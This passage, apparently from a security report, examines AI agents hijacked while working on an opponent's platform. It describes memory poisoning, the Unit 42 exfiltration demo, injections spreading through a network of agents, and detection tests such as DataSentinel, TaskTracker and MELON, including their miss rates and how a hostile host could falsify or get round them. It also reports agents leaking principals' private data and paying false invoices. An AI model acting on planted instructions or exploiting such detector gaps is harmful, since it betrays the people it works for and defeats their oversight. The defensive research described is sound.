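The judges in the competition could attribute a false report to the attacker because they knew which act the attacker wanted, which a principal seldom knows. Checking the requested work will often expose an ordinary error, as checking the mailbox would have in Ash's case. But it may not expose an attack, because a hijacked agent can finish the requested work and also do what the attacker wanted.

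The systems an agent has worked on are a better guide to the cause of a false report. Suppose ordinary error produces a false report in one task per thousand, and an attack produces one in five of every thousand tasks it targets. If only one task in a thousand is attacked, a million tasks will yield about 1,000 false reports from error and 5 from attacks, so a principal who finds one can reasonably suspect a mistake. If the agent works on an opponent's platform and is attacked in every task, there will still be about 1,000 false reports from error, but attacks will produce 5,000, or five out of every six.

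## Planted memories that act after the agent returns

Material an agent reads on an opponent's platform can corrupt the agent's long-term memory and cause harm weeks later, as in Chu's example of a document found in a routine search. Researchers call this memory poisoning. The memory stores notes, summaries and preferences from one session (a single conversation or task) for use in later ones. The opponent doesn't need access to this memory, because the agent writes the harmful entry itself after reading the opponent's text.

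### From a false approval to a payment

Suppose the chair seller's terms of sale include a line saying that the clinic has approved the seller and pays its invoices without a second check. On 30 May, the clinic asks its agent to summarise the terms. The summary is accurate, but the agent also saves a note that the seller is approved and its invoices need no second check. On 13 July, the clinic asks the agent to pay its outstanding invoices. The agent searches its memory for the seller's name, finds the note and pays for chairs that never arrived. A manager who reviewed the July session would see the agent apparently following clinic policy.

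This example combines two published ones. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's document that contains a temporary payment procedure. The agent saves the payment details without the expiry date and later pays an obsolete account. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that falsely claims that a user's team has approved a password manager. Three weeks later, the assistant recommends the product because of that claim.

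In each case, the note omits something the agent could have recorded, such as who made the claim or when the claim would expire. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adds that the agent usually rewrites what it read. The note then looks like the agent's own writing, and a filter that checks its wording finds nothing suspicious.

Chen and colleagues measured how often planted content survives each stage. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5).

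| Stage reached | Share of all cases |
|---|---:|
| Agent wrote to its memory | 91.1% |
| The planted meaning was in the saved entry | 84.2% |
| A later session recalled it | 76.1% |
| The agent adopted it | 53.7% |
| The intended harm occurred | 50.3% |

Attacks failed most often after the agent had retrieved the planted entry and had to decide whether to use it. Few failed earlier, so these agents saved almost anything. The 50% figure doesn't estimate the danger of an ordinary document, because the researchers designed each later task to give the agent a natural reason to recall the entry. In some cases the planted text also arrived as a user's message, which requires more access than a seller gets by supplying a document.

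### A demonstration on Amazon's agent service

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows the delay in a commercial product. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and Amazon's Nova Premier model. When a session ends, a model summarises it. The service can keep the summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions.

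The victim gave the assistant a link to a travel guide that contained hidden text. The assistant answered normally, because the hidden text targeted the summary, not the conversation. The summary then included the attacker's instructions. When the victim returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly. It also sent the details to the attacker's server, but the victim saw only the confirmation.

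Unit 42 gives no success rate, and it left Amazon's optional filter for prompt attacks off. Amazon replied that the filter is effective against such attacks, and Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this one.

Businesses have also tried to plant memories in real assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of email traffic and found 50 prompts in which 31 companies asked an assistant to remember them, for example as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind links and buttons that offered to summarise a page. Whether a prompt changed an assistant's memory varied between products, and Microsoft did not measure how many did.

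### How SAFE-Mem limits what a memory can authorise

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. A planted approval accurately records what a document claimed, and becomes harmful only when the agent treats it as the principal's decision.

Li and colleagues therefore let the agent keep the claim but restrict its use. SAFE-Mem ranks claims by how much they would bind the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule, permission. It also gives each claim an authority, the highest rank its source is entitled to set. A user's own words can set a permission, while a web page can only describe. The claim then counts at the lower of the two:

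effective level = min(kind of claim, authority of source)

A request retrieves only claims whose effective level is at least as high as the request requires. The false approval of the password manager is a permission by kind, but it counts only as a description because it comes from a web page. The assistant can use it to answer "What did that review say?" but not to choose a product for the team. Another label, scope, records whom the authority covers, so one user cannot set another's preferences.

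The researchers tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues. They put 6,240 cases into one user's memory, 3,241 of them attacks, and then made the later requests meant to trigger 2,999 of the attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. They measured usefulness by checking whether the assistant remembered what users had asked it to remember, and whether it could answer questions from LoCoMo, a separate benchmark about long conversations. Each cell gives the result without SAFE-Mem, then with it.

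| Model | Attack success | Remembered on request | Correct about long conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7%, then 2.6% | 75.9%, then 86.3% | 50.2%, then 61.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8%, then 6.2% | 79.5%, then 85.9% | 39.5%, then 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9%, then 1.5% | 71.5%, then 84.3% | 50.4%, then 53.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1%, then 1.9% | 78.3%, then 83.1% | 44.2%, then 47.0% |

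SAFE-Mem seems to make agents safer, and it also seems to make them more useful because it includes a better memory system than the one it replaced. With that system and no restrictions, the two GPT models answered 64.9% and 58.4% of the long-conversation questions correctly, so the restrictions lowered accuracy by just under four percentage points. SAFE-Mem also makes 18% to 20% more model calls. On another benchmark, it raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 45.2% to 58.2% but lowered its accuracy on questions that combine information from several sessions from 39.1% to 33.1%.

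A stricter method by Louck, which withholds everything derived from outside material, stopped about as many attacks. But GPT-5.6-terra then retained only 9.6% of what users had asked it to keep, because most of those requests came with a document or web page attached.

SAFE-Mem's protection has gaps that matter to a principal whose agent visits an opponent. It doesn't cover false facts that need no special authority, such as a claim that a rival has run out of chairs. It also relies on source labels from the agent's software, which a hostile host can forge. The buttons Microsoft found pose a similar problem because they put a company's text into the user's own message.

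The planted claims also stayed in the store in 38.0% of attack cases with GPT-5.6-terra, although the assistant retrieved them for the later request in only 1.1%. If the clinic moved its notes to a system without these restrictions, the claims could become active again.

### Spread to the principal's other agents

A principal may run several agents that share files or send each other messages. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent worked for a person and became active every few minutes to read and act. The agents' models ranged from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class.

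In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message asking it to fetch its principal's private wallet data, send the data back and pass the message to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed the data and chose the next recipient. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls that the victims' principals paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

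*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a later Microsoft post (Huang, Payne et al., 2026), describes such messages passing through more than 100 agents. The original account supports only six, on a platform with more than 100. The test shows that a message can pass through every agent in a small group, but not how far it would spread in a large one.

The attacker in that test was an outsider. An agent returning to the clinic would have an advantage because the clinic's other agents already rely on its messages. The purchasing agent could tell the accounts agent that the seller is approved, and the accounts agent could save a note that names purchasing, rather than the seller, as the source. Microsoft Research observed a request lose its source in this way when an attacker asked one agent to collect information from another. The first agent rewrote the request in friendly words, and the second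 disclosed its principal's medical schedule and emergency contact without learning who wanted them.

Asking a second agent for confirmation may not help either. In another test, three agents run by the attacker each named the other two as independent sources, and many of the agents they contacted accepted this as proof. In the clinic, the accounts agent and the purchasing agent might agree only because both rely on the same planted note.

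Agents that share a memory can affect each other without sending messages. Li and colleagues tested a hospital-records agent whose users shared one memory, in which a malicious user had planted misleading examples. When another user asked questions and there was no defence, 69% of the code the agent ran looked up the wrong patient. A defence called SAFE-Mem stopped all such code from running, but the agent still wrote it for 72% of the questions.

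In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) combined lasting memory with messages between agents. They found 31 places in three open-source agent frameworks where an agent could save text that the software would later show to a model. Planted text spread across three hops between different frameworks without any human action after the first message. The researchers withheld the details while developers worked on fixes and gave no exact success rates, so the result shows that such spread is possible but not how likely it is.

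Warnings can also spread among agents. Some agents on Microsoft's platform began posting about suspicious messages, and one wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. There was no comparison group, so the manifesto may not have caused the refusals.

### What starting afresh would achieve

Resetting a suspect agent takes more than opening a new conversation, because the software reloads whatever the agent saved. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a framework that loads an instruction file at the start of every session, and the model follows the file without checking whether its contents are legitimate. The table draws on the places listed by Zha and Wang and by Lin, Hao and colleagues in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

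| What to erase | How planted content could return | What the principal loses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The agent resumes the old conversation | Details of unfinished work |
| Notes, summaries and preferences | A later request retrieves them | What the agent has learned about the principal |
| Start-up instruction files | The software loads them in every session | Standing rules, unless a clean copy exists |
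| Scheduled tasks and saved plans | The software runs them without a new request | Recurring work |
| Scripts and learned procedures | The agent reuses them | Methods that worked |
| Search indexes and caches | They hold copies of deleted entries | Little, if the software can rebuild them |
| Shared stores and other agents' memories | Another agent passes the content back | Other agents' work |

The principal should move the activity logs out of the agent's reach but keep them, since they may be the only record of what happened. The model normally needs no cleaning, because a visit doesn't change its trained parameters.

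Erasing only the bad entries would preserve more work, but it is unreliable. When Chen and colleagues gave poisoned agents a general request to clean up their memories, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but did so without losing useful memories in only 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory system, the success rate was 93% in one agent program and 24% in the other.

The hardest entries to repair combine something true with something planted, such as a note that gives the seller's real delivery times and its false approval. *memorywire* (2026) tested ways to recover from 30 planted entries, and every automatic method that kept the rest of the memory failed on this type. The test scores a recovery as

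score = 2EU / (E + U) × R

where E is the share of planted content removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures whether the planted content stays away. Wiping everything makes U zero and doing nothing makes E zero, so both score zero. That is a reasonable way to compare repair tools, but a principal who fears another false payment would not consider the two equally bad.

Deletion can also destroy far more than the principal intended, because an agent builds new notes from old ones. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting a source also erased every memory derived from it. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. However, leaving derived memories in place can allow harm to persist. In another study they cite, removing harmful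 learned procedures restored little of an agent's performance until the researchers also removed the procedures derived from them.

The principal can avoid most of this by restoring a copy of the agent saved before the visit, losing only the work done since. But the clinic sent its agent out to bring back information, and the seller supplied that information. Giving the returning agent's report to the restored copy would bring back the false approval, and discarding the report would mean the visit achieved nothing.

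A reset also can't recover the payment or the booking details, or withdraw messages sent to other companies. If the agent revealed the clinic's $180 price ceiling, the seller still knows it. The restored agent has no record of the leak, so it may negotiate with the same limit unless the clinic changes it.

People also remember what the agent told them. A manager who read in May that the seller was approved may repeat this to the new agent in August. The agent would then receive the claim directly from the principal, and SAFE-Mem would give the claim the principal's full authority.

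## Tests for recognising a turned agent

An agent can complete its task on an opponent's platform and return working for the opponent. Its final report may not reveal this, so the principal needs other evidence. Intelligence services had the same problem with people who reported by radio from enemy territory. One solution was the duress signal, a sign prearranged with headquarters to show that the sender was under enemy control.

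### The missing security checks

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) parachuted Dutch agents into the German-occupied Netherlands to organise resistance. Each radio operator put deliberate errors, called security checks, into their messages. If the checks were missing, London was supposed to suspect that the Germans had captured the operator.

The Germans captured the operator Huub Lauwers in March 1942 and forced him to transmit to London. He left out his security checks, confident that London would notice. London told him to expect another agent, whom the Germans caught on arrival. The deception lasted more than a year, and the Germans called it Englandspiel, the "England game". *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) reports from SOE's files that the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London by April 1943. Of the 56 agents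 SOE sent up to October 1943, 43 met a German reception party and only eight survived.

London seems to have blamed the missing checks on carelessness. It radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks", which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed. SOE's post-mortem found that the section's chief had ignored serious doubts raised in July 1942, and it criticised a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

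The same kind of signal worked when the receiver acted on it instead of explaining it away. Willem van der Reyden, a captured operator for Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, also left out his security check, according to radiokootwijk.nu's *Het Englandspiel totaal*. TracesOfWar's *England game* reports that MI6 then broke contact.

A code word is also useless if the agent does not know that it has been turned. Lauwers knew who was controlling him, but an AI agent may not. Suppose the clinic buying chairs tells its agent to end every report with a code word, and to omit the word if anyone else has tried to direct it. An agent that has mistaken the seller's text for the clinic's wishes will include the word in good faith, as will an agent that believes a false delivery date.

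A code word might still catch some cases like the one in the Friendly Fire demonstration, where two models noticed something wrong and ran the attacker's program anyway. But a seller that hosts the agent can read the code word in the agent's instructions and add it to the report.

Questioning the agent has similar limits. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues asked models to list the requests they were about to carry out. The models often gave generic replies, such as a promise to provide accurate information, and occasionally invented requests.

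Researchers have developed tests that do not depend on the agent's own opinion of whether it has been turned, but few examine an agent after it has acted. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences intervene before the model has processed its input. Most of the tests below were designed to stop an attack in progress, so a principal who wants to examine a returned agent has to adapt them.

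### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check gives a model a small secret task along with the outside material. For example, the model has to repeat a random seven-letter key and ignore the text that follows. If the model follows an order in that text instead, the key will be missing from its answer. The check works even if the principal does not know what the order was.

The check can run on the agent itself or on a separate model. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves checks on the agent itself out of its comparison of defences because the agent may already have acted by the time they reveal an attack. That delay matters less to a principal examining a returned agent. A bigger problem is that a turned agent still appears to do its original work, so it may also perform the secret task and pass the check.

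Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, used a separate model and trained it to be unusually gullible, so that it would follow planted orders more readily than an ordinary model. If x is the outside material, s is the instruction that contains the key k, and g is the gullible model, the rule is:

flag x if k does not appear in g(s, x)

The researchers repeatedly searched for planted text that could get past the current detector, then retrained the detector to catch it. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor.

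In tests on nine existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the contaminated samples in any category and wrongly flagged one of 700 clean ones. Without the special training, the check missed up to 21% of contaminated samples and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean ones. One false alarm in 700 is also consistent with a true rate of 0.5%. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 clean items would set off at least one false alarm about 39% of the time.

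These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests used small models from 2023 and 2024 on short tasks such as spotting spam or summarising a sentence. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of queries that tried to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. In its original tests, DataSentinel had caught every sample from one automated method with the same aim.

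The newer evaluation is a hard test for DataSentinel, which is designed to detect text that pulls a model away from its task, because the evaluation's queries often just ask for the information. But an opponent in a negotiation can also just ask. If a seller asks for the most the clinic could pay, the agent may answer even though the message contains no injected instruction.

DataSentinel also did badly when the planted text was meant to change the model's answer to its own task rather than give it a new task. In one such test, it missed 87% of the samples. A seller who wants the clinic's agent to keep shopping but choose the wrong chair has much the same aim.

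### Comparing internal activity before and after reading

Abdelnabi and colleagues' method, TaskTracker, looks inside the model that does the work. It records the model's internal activity after the model has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read the outside material. The difference is

Δ = activity(request + material) − activity(request)

A simple classifier then labels Δ as the effect of either ordinary information or a new task. The researchers trained it on harmless planted requests, such as trivia questions, and tested it on types of attack that were not in its training data.

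TaskTracker's performance is measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen contaminated example higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TaskTracker scored at least 0.99 on all six models tested. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents and several languages, it scored 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 with it.

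A test with an AUC of 0.99 can catch far more contaminated examples than one with an AUC of 0.934. If the scores of clean and contaminated examples follow bell curves of equal width, and the principal accepts false alarms on 2% of clean examples, the first test catches about 89% of contaminated examples and the second about 53%.

TaskTracker detects that a model has taken in an order, which doesn't mean the model has been turned. Its scores were similar whether or not the model had obeyed. The principal can therefore conclude from an alarm that someone tried to redirect the agent, but still has to find out what the agent did.

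Material that legitimately contains instructions can also raise the score. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had one model summarise harmless chat transcripts, a related measure averaged 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for attacks. Strongly warning the model to ignore instructions in the transcripts reduced the average to 0.54. An agent that has to follow a seller's ordering procedure cannot ignore all the seller's instructions, so it might cause more false alarms.

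These are 2024 results on open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a principal who rents a closed model generally lacks.

A principal without that access could look for unusual patterns in the agent's behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, trained a classifier on 21 features of agents' runs, such as how far each step strayed from the wording of the task. Its AUC was 0.853 when the training and test runs came from the same scenarios, partly because it was identifying which model was running. On new scenarios, its AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57, about as good as guessing. In the example Wang examined step by step, hijacked and sound runs looked the same until the harmful action.

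### Rerunning the agent without its request

A sound agent's actions should depend on what its principal asked for. MELON tests this by running the agent a second time on the same outside material, with the request replaced by a neutral instruction, such as to summarise the material. If both runs try to take the same action, something in the material probably caused it.

Suppose the original agent is buying chairs for a clinic and reads a listing with a hidden instruction to email the clinic's payroll file to the seller. Both the original and the masked copy, which was not given the chair-buying task, try to send the file, so MELON stops the original before it acts. If the original had been about to compare two prices, nothing would have prompted the masked copy to do the same.

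The two runs may reach the planted instruction at different times, since the original agent often works on its real task first. MELON therefore saves every action from the masked run and compares each new action from the original run with all of them. It also counts two actions as a match if they are similar but not identical.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

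| Measure | No defence | MELON |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack success, average of four attacks | 16.1% | 0.24% |
| Attack success, strongest attack | 51.0% | 0.95% |
| User's task completed during attacks | 69.1% | 58.8% |
| User's task completed without attacks | 80.4% | 68.0% |

MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 ordinary tasks (9.3%). The researchers argue that the alarms flagged real risks, because in all nine tasks the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. That argument may be fair for an office assistant, but an agent sent to an opponent's platform often has to follow instructions it finds there, even to place an order.

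MELON's misses are more worrying for a principal whose agent negotiates. The researchers examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models, and in 48 of them the agent did the harm through its written reply. MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect harm in a reply. When the agent sends an email with a tool, MELON compares the recipient but not the contents. The clinic's agent has to write to the seller anyway, so this comparison could not distinguish a harmless counteroffer from one that reveals the $180 ceiling.

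A masked rerun would also miss an agent that acts on false information. If the seller invents a rival bidder, the agent may offer too much, but it is still making an offer because the clinic asked for chairs. The masked copy would make no offer, so the original would pass the test.

The "provable" in the paper's full title refers to a version that reruns the agent with many different neutral instructions and averages the results. If sound actions have an average similarity of 0.3, hijacked ones have 0.7 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the chance of an error with n reruns is at most

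exp(−2n × 0.2²)

With 100 reruns, that is about 0.03%. The formula assumes that errors in different reruns are independent, but the same model reads the same material each time and may repeat its mistake. Even a single rerun roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

The MELON results date from early 2025 and cover GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, with four fixed attack wordings. They show that the idea worked on those models, but are little evidence of how much it would add to a 2026 model that already resists most such wordings.

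### Canaries for one's own agent

A principal can also plant canaries for its own agent. The clinic could put a fake payroll file in a folder the agent can open but never needs. If the agent opens the file, the clinic has a reason to investigate, whatever the final report contains. This test needs no access to the model and no judgement about wording.

Canaries worked well against intruders in Tracebit's tests, but those intruders were searching for valuables. A turned purchasing agent that only pays too much has no reason to open a payroll file, so an untouched canary is weak evidence that an agent hasn't been turned. Canaries can also cause false alarms, as when a legitimate agent used a planted key in Ghifiardi's experiment.

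A canary can also be a secret word in the agent's instructions that should never appear in its output. The open-source tool Rebuff included such a check, and *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that it performed poorly. One weakness is that an agent can reveal the substance of its instructions without repeating the secret word.

Wang's canaries are unique codes inside the planted attack text, which let a researcher follow the text through an agent's work. Wang used them in 950 runs with five models and recorded whether each code reached the agent, entered its memory, passed to a second agent and left in an outgoing message. The codes reached all five models. GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's order in 53% of attacked runs without defences, and two Claude models did so in none of 164.

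A principal can use such codes to rehearse an attack before sending an agent out. A real opponent's text won't contain them, but step-by-step logs can serve a similar purpose. In 22 compromised runs, Wang used word matching to trace each outgoing message back to the material that had caused it, and was right every time. Because the runs were already known to be compromised, this shows that logs can be used to explain a hijacking but not that they can be used to detect one.

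In one kind of attack, the agent sent the requested report to a supervisor and then a second one to the attacker. A principal who checked only that the supervisor had received the report would have found nothing wrong. Counting outgoing messages would have helped, since GPT-4o-mini sent an average of 1.26 reports in compromised runs, compared with 0.57 in clean runs.

The clinic could also mark the information it gives the agent. It might include a contact address that it uses nowhere else and tell the agent to keep the address private. Any mail to that address would show that the agent, its host or someone in between had passed it on. A lack of mail would prove little, because the seller could have the address and never write to it.

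### What an alarm means

Suppose a test catches 90% of turned agents and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. How far the principal should trust an alarm depends on how many agents are turned in the first place. If that share is b, then

P(turned, given an alarm) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.02(1 − b))

The table applies the test to 10,000 agents.

| | 1 in 200 turned | 1 in 5 turned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turned agents flagged | 45 of 50 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
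| Sound agents flagged | 199 of 9,950 | 160 of 8,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 18% | 92% |
| Share of passing agents that are turned | 0.05% | 2.5% |

If 1 in 200 agents is turned, more than four in five alarms are false, and the staff who investigate them may learn to dismiss alarms, as London dismissed the missing checks. If 1 in 5 is turned, the principal can take almost every alarm seriously but should worry more about the agents that pass. If a turned agent costs the clinic $8,000, as in the price-search example, each agent that passes carries an expected loss of about $200.

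The lower figure may be too high for agents that read ordinary web pages, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million. But an opponent who controls the platform can attack every visitor several times. In the concealment competition, Claude Opus 4.5 did the harmful act in about 2.1% of attempts. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed in about 19% of visits. Attempts are rarely independent and newer models resist better, so the 19% is an illustration of a hostile deployment, not an estimate.

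Real tests can be much worse than this imaginary one. If 1 in 200 agents were turned and the test wrongly flagged 9.3% of sound agents, as MELON did, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. If 1 in 5 were turned and the test caught only 38.3% of them, DataSentinel's rate on requests for hidden instructions, passing would lower the chance that an agent was turned only from 20% to nearly 14%.

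A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If 1 in 200 agents is turned, an agent flagged by one test has an 18% chance of being turned, and an agent flagged by two equally good tests has a 91% chance. SOE's post-mortem in effect recommended something similar when it criticised the failure to test the suspicions. Running the same test again would add much less, because it would probably produce the same errors.

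### Tests that the opponent can see or falsify

These calculations assume that the opponent does not interfere with the test. This assumption is most reasonable when the principal runs the agent on its own machine and tests its records there. The clinic would then have every message the agent received and every action it took. It could run a known-answer check on the seller's messages, repeat the visit with the request masked, and count what the agent sent, all without the seller seeing.

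A seller who runs the platform cannot change those records but can watch the agent. If the agent stops bargaining whenever a detector raises an alarm, the seller learns which messages set it off. London's reminder about security checks helped the Germans in the same way. The clinic can avoid this by testing silently, or after the visit, but then the agent may do more harm before anyone stops it.

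Liu and colleagues and Abdelnabi and colleagues both published their code, so the seller could also test messages on the same detectors in advance. Earlier work cited by Wang shows that attackers who adapt to a detector do much better than results on fixed test sets suggest.

An opponent may prefer to cause a false alarm. In August 1943, two captured SOE agents, code-named Sprout and Chive, escaped and later told London the truth about the Dutch network. The Germans had meanwhile sent a message, supposedly from another agent, accusing them of working for Germany. The British held both men in Brixton Prison. A catalogue entry at The National Archives shows that by then Britain was setting up arrangements to deal with returning SOE agents whom the Germans might have turned. A seller could similarly fill its pages with obvious injections that no modern agent would obey. The clinic might then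 discard a sound agent's accurate report, or switch the detector off.

If the seller hosts the agent, tests that run on the seller's machine prove almost nothing by themselves. The seller can supply the secret key, report false readings of the model's internal activity and avoid touching a canary file. The clinic would need evidence from outside the machine, such as attestation or a second copy of the agent running elsewhere.

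A test can work even when the opponent sees it, as long as they don't recognise it as a test. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later described sending a Dutch operator a message so badly garbled that no ordinary agent could have decoded it. Expert German codebreakers could, and the reply convinced Marks that the Germans were in control. He reported this, but his superiors took no action.

The clinic could have its agent look up several things on the seller's site, including a few the clinic already knows, such as a rival's current stock or the price another customer paid last week. A wrong answer would show that something had gone wrong, even if the agent had followed no planted instructions and believed everything it reported. The test questions would have to look like the others, because a seller who could pick them out would answer them truthfully and lie about the rest.

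## Safeguards that do not rely on the agent's honesty

Tests for turned agents miss some of them and wrongly flag some agents that haven't been turned, and an opponent who hosts the agent can falsify the results of most tests. A principal can instead collect evidence about the run from a source other than the agent, or restrict the agent so tightly that an opponent gains little by turning it. Researchers worked on both approaches in the 1990s, when they first studied malicious hosts.

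### Execution traces

*Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) proposed a way to detect a host's attacks on an agent's code, data or order of execution. According to NIST's 1999 guide, the host records each instruction it runs for the agent. If an instruction depends on something outside the program, such as a price from the host's database, the host also signs the entry. When the agent leaves, the host submits a hash of the record, a short value that no longer matches if anyone edits the record. An owner who becomes suspicious can demand the full record, check it against the hash and rerun the agent on the same inputs.

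Suppose the chair seller hosts the clinic's agent. The trace shows that the agent accepted an offer of $190, above its limit of $180. In a rerun, the agent would refuse the offer, which would prove that the seller interfered. But if the seller had falsely told the agent that a rival had run out of chairs, the rerun would match the original, because the agent responded correctly to what it was told. The clinic would at least have the false statement with the seller's signature.

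The records in Vigna's scheme can be very large, and nobody checks them unless something looks wrong, which may not happen when a turned agent returns. *A protocol to detect malicious hosts attacks by using reference states* (1999) changes the scheme so that each host immediately checks the previous host's work, but this helps only if the two hosts are not working together. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* describes a related check for large calculations shared among computers. The check has a high probability of catching a machine that claims work it did not do.

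An exact rerun is harder with a language model because its output is normally partly random. The clinic could instead treat the model's replies as outside inputs and ask the model provider to sign them. Rerunning only the client program would then show whether the seller had altered the instructions, dropped a message or forged a tool request. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, a University of Southampton thesis, similarly treats older agents as black boxes and records what goes in and comes out.

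Even a perfect trace covers only the run the host chooses to hand over. A seller who reset the agent 150 times to find its price ceiling could submit only the last run. If the agent used the clinic's account with the model provider, the clinic could catch this by comparing the number of model requests in the trace with the number on its bill.

### Signed results

When an agent collects offers from several sellers, each seller can try to alter the offers collected before its own. NIST's guide describes a defence in which the agent carries a list of secret keys, seals each offer with a different key and destroys that key before moving on. A hostile seller then can't forge the seals on earlier offers, but it can copy the unused keys. If the agent later returns to that seller or visits an accomplice, the seller or accomplice can rewrite the offers sealed with those keys.

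*Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents* (1998) presents methods that let an agent's owner detect, when the agent returns, whether the results it collected were changed. In the version NIST describes, each host signs its own offer together with a fingerprint of all the earlier offers and the name of the next host. The host also encrypts its offer so that only the agent's owner can read it. This prevents a host from changing its own offer after seeing where the agent went next.

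Two colluding sellers may still be able to remove the offers made between theirs. If the second and fifth sellers work together, the fifth can pass the agent back to the second, which signs a new entry and drops the offers from the third and fourth. The clinic receives a chain of valid signatures with two sellers missing. It would notice only if it knew which sellers the agent had planned to visit.

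Signatures would also help an agent that stays on the clinic's own machine and trades through a marketplace. If every seller signed its messages, a hostile marketplace could not insert an instruction into an honest seller's offer or later rewrite the log without breaking a signature. The marketplace could still delay or withhold an offer. A seller could also sign a false delivery date, because a signature proves only who made a statement.

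### Replicated agents and voting

A principal can send the same agent to several hosts and accept the answer that most of them return. Suppose each of three hosts is hostile with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are hostile is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each host independently has a 10% chance of being hostile, voting among three hosts reduces the risk of a hostile majority to 2.8%, and voting among five reduces it to about 0.9%. Voting works only if most hosts are honest. If each host had a 60% chance of being hostile, three hosts would have a hostile majority 65% of the time.

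*Cryptographic Support for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing* (Minsky, van Renesse and colleagues, 1996) studies agents that do a job in stages, visiting a different host for each. It describes running several copies of the agent and taking a vote after every stage. This tolerates more faults than a single vote at the end, because an error in one copy at one stage does not carry into the next.

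Voting among copies of an agent is not enough on its own. With three copies, any two hostile machines on the network could pretend to belong to the last stage and outvote the honest copy. The copies therefore need to prove where they came from. One solution is to split a secret into pieces so that only a majority of the copies can reconstruct it, and to split it again after each vote so that hostile hosts from different stages cannot pool their pieces.

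Running extra copies uses more computing resources but need not take longer, because a vote can finish without waiting for the slowest copy. In one experiment by Minsky and colleagues, 2% of hosts were 350 times slower than normal. A single agent took about six times as long as it would have without slow hosts, while three voting copies took about 20% longer.

The 2.8% figure assumes that the hosts are the only source of error. If all three agents read the same planted page, three honest hosts will return the same wrong answer. The chance of a wrong result is then

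q + (1 − q) × 0.028

where q is the probability that the page is false. If q is 5%, voting reduces the risk from 14.5% to 7.7%, and adding more hosts can never reduce it below 5%. On an opponent's own website, q might be 50%. Voting would then reduce the risk only from 55% to 51%.

Running a different model on each host would help against an injection that works on only one model. But many attacks in the concealment competition worked on several models, and a false price list could mislead every model without any injection.

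Minsky and colleagues also assume that honest copies given the same inputs produce the same output, but three honest language-model agents may word their reports differently or negotiate different deals. The clinic could still take a vote on facts such as a price, a delivery date or whether an item is in stock.

Replication also makes secrets harder to keep. If three hosts can each read the clinic's $180 ceiling, and each independently has a 10% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one hostile host learns the ceiling is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The clinic should use replicated agents for checking facts and keep the ceiling out of their instructions.

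### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's operating system cannot read. As the program loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The signed statement, called an attestation, can include a random number from the principal, which stops the host from presenting an old statement as a new one. The clinic would check the signature, compare the fingerprint with that of the software it meant to run, and only then send the agent its price ceiling.

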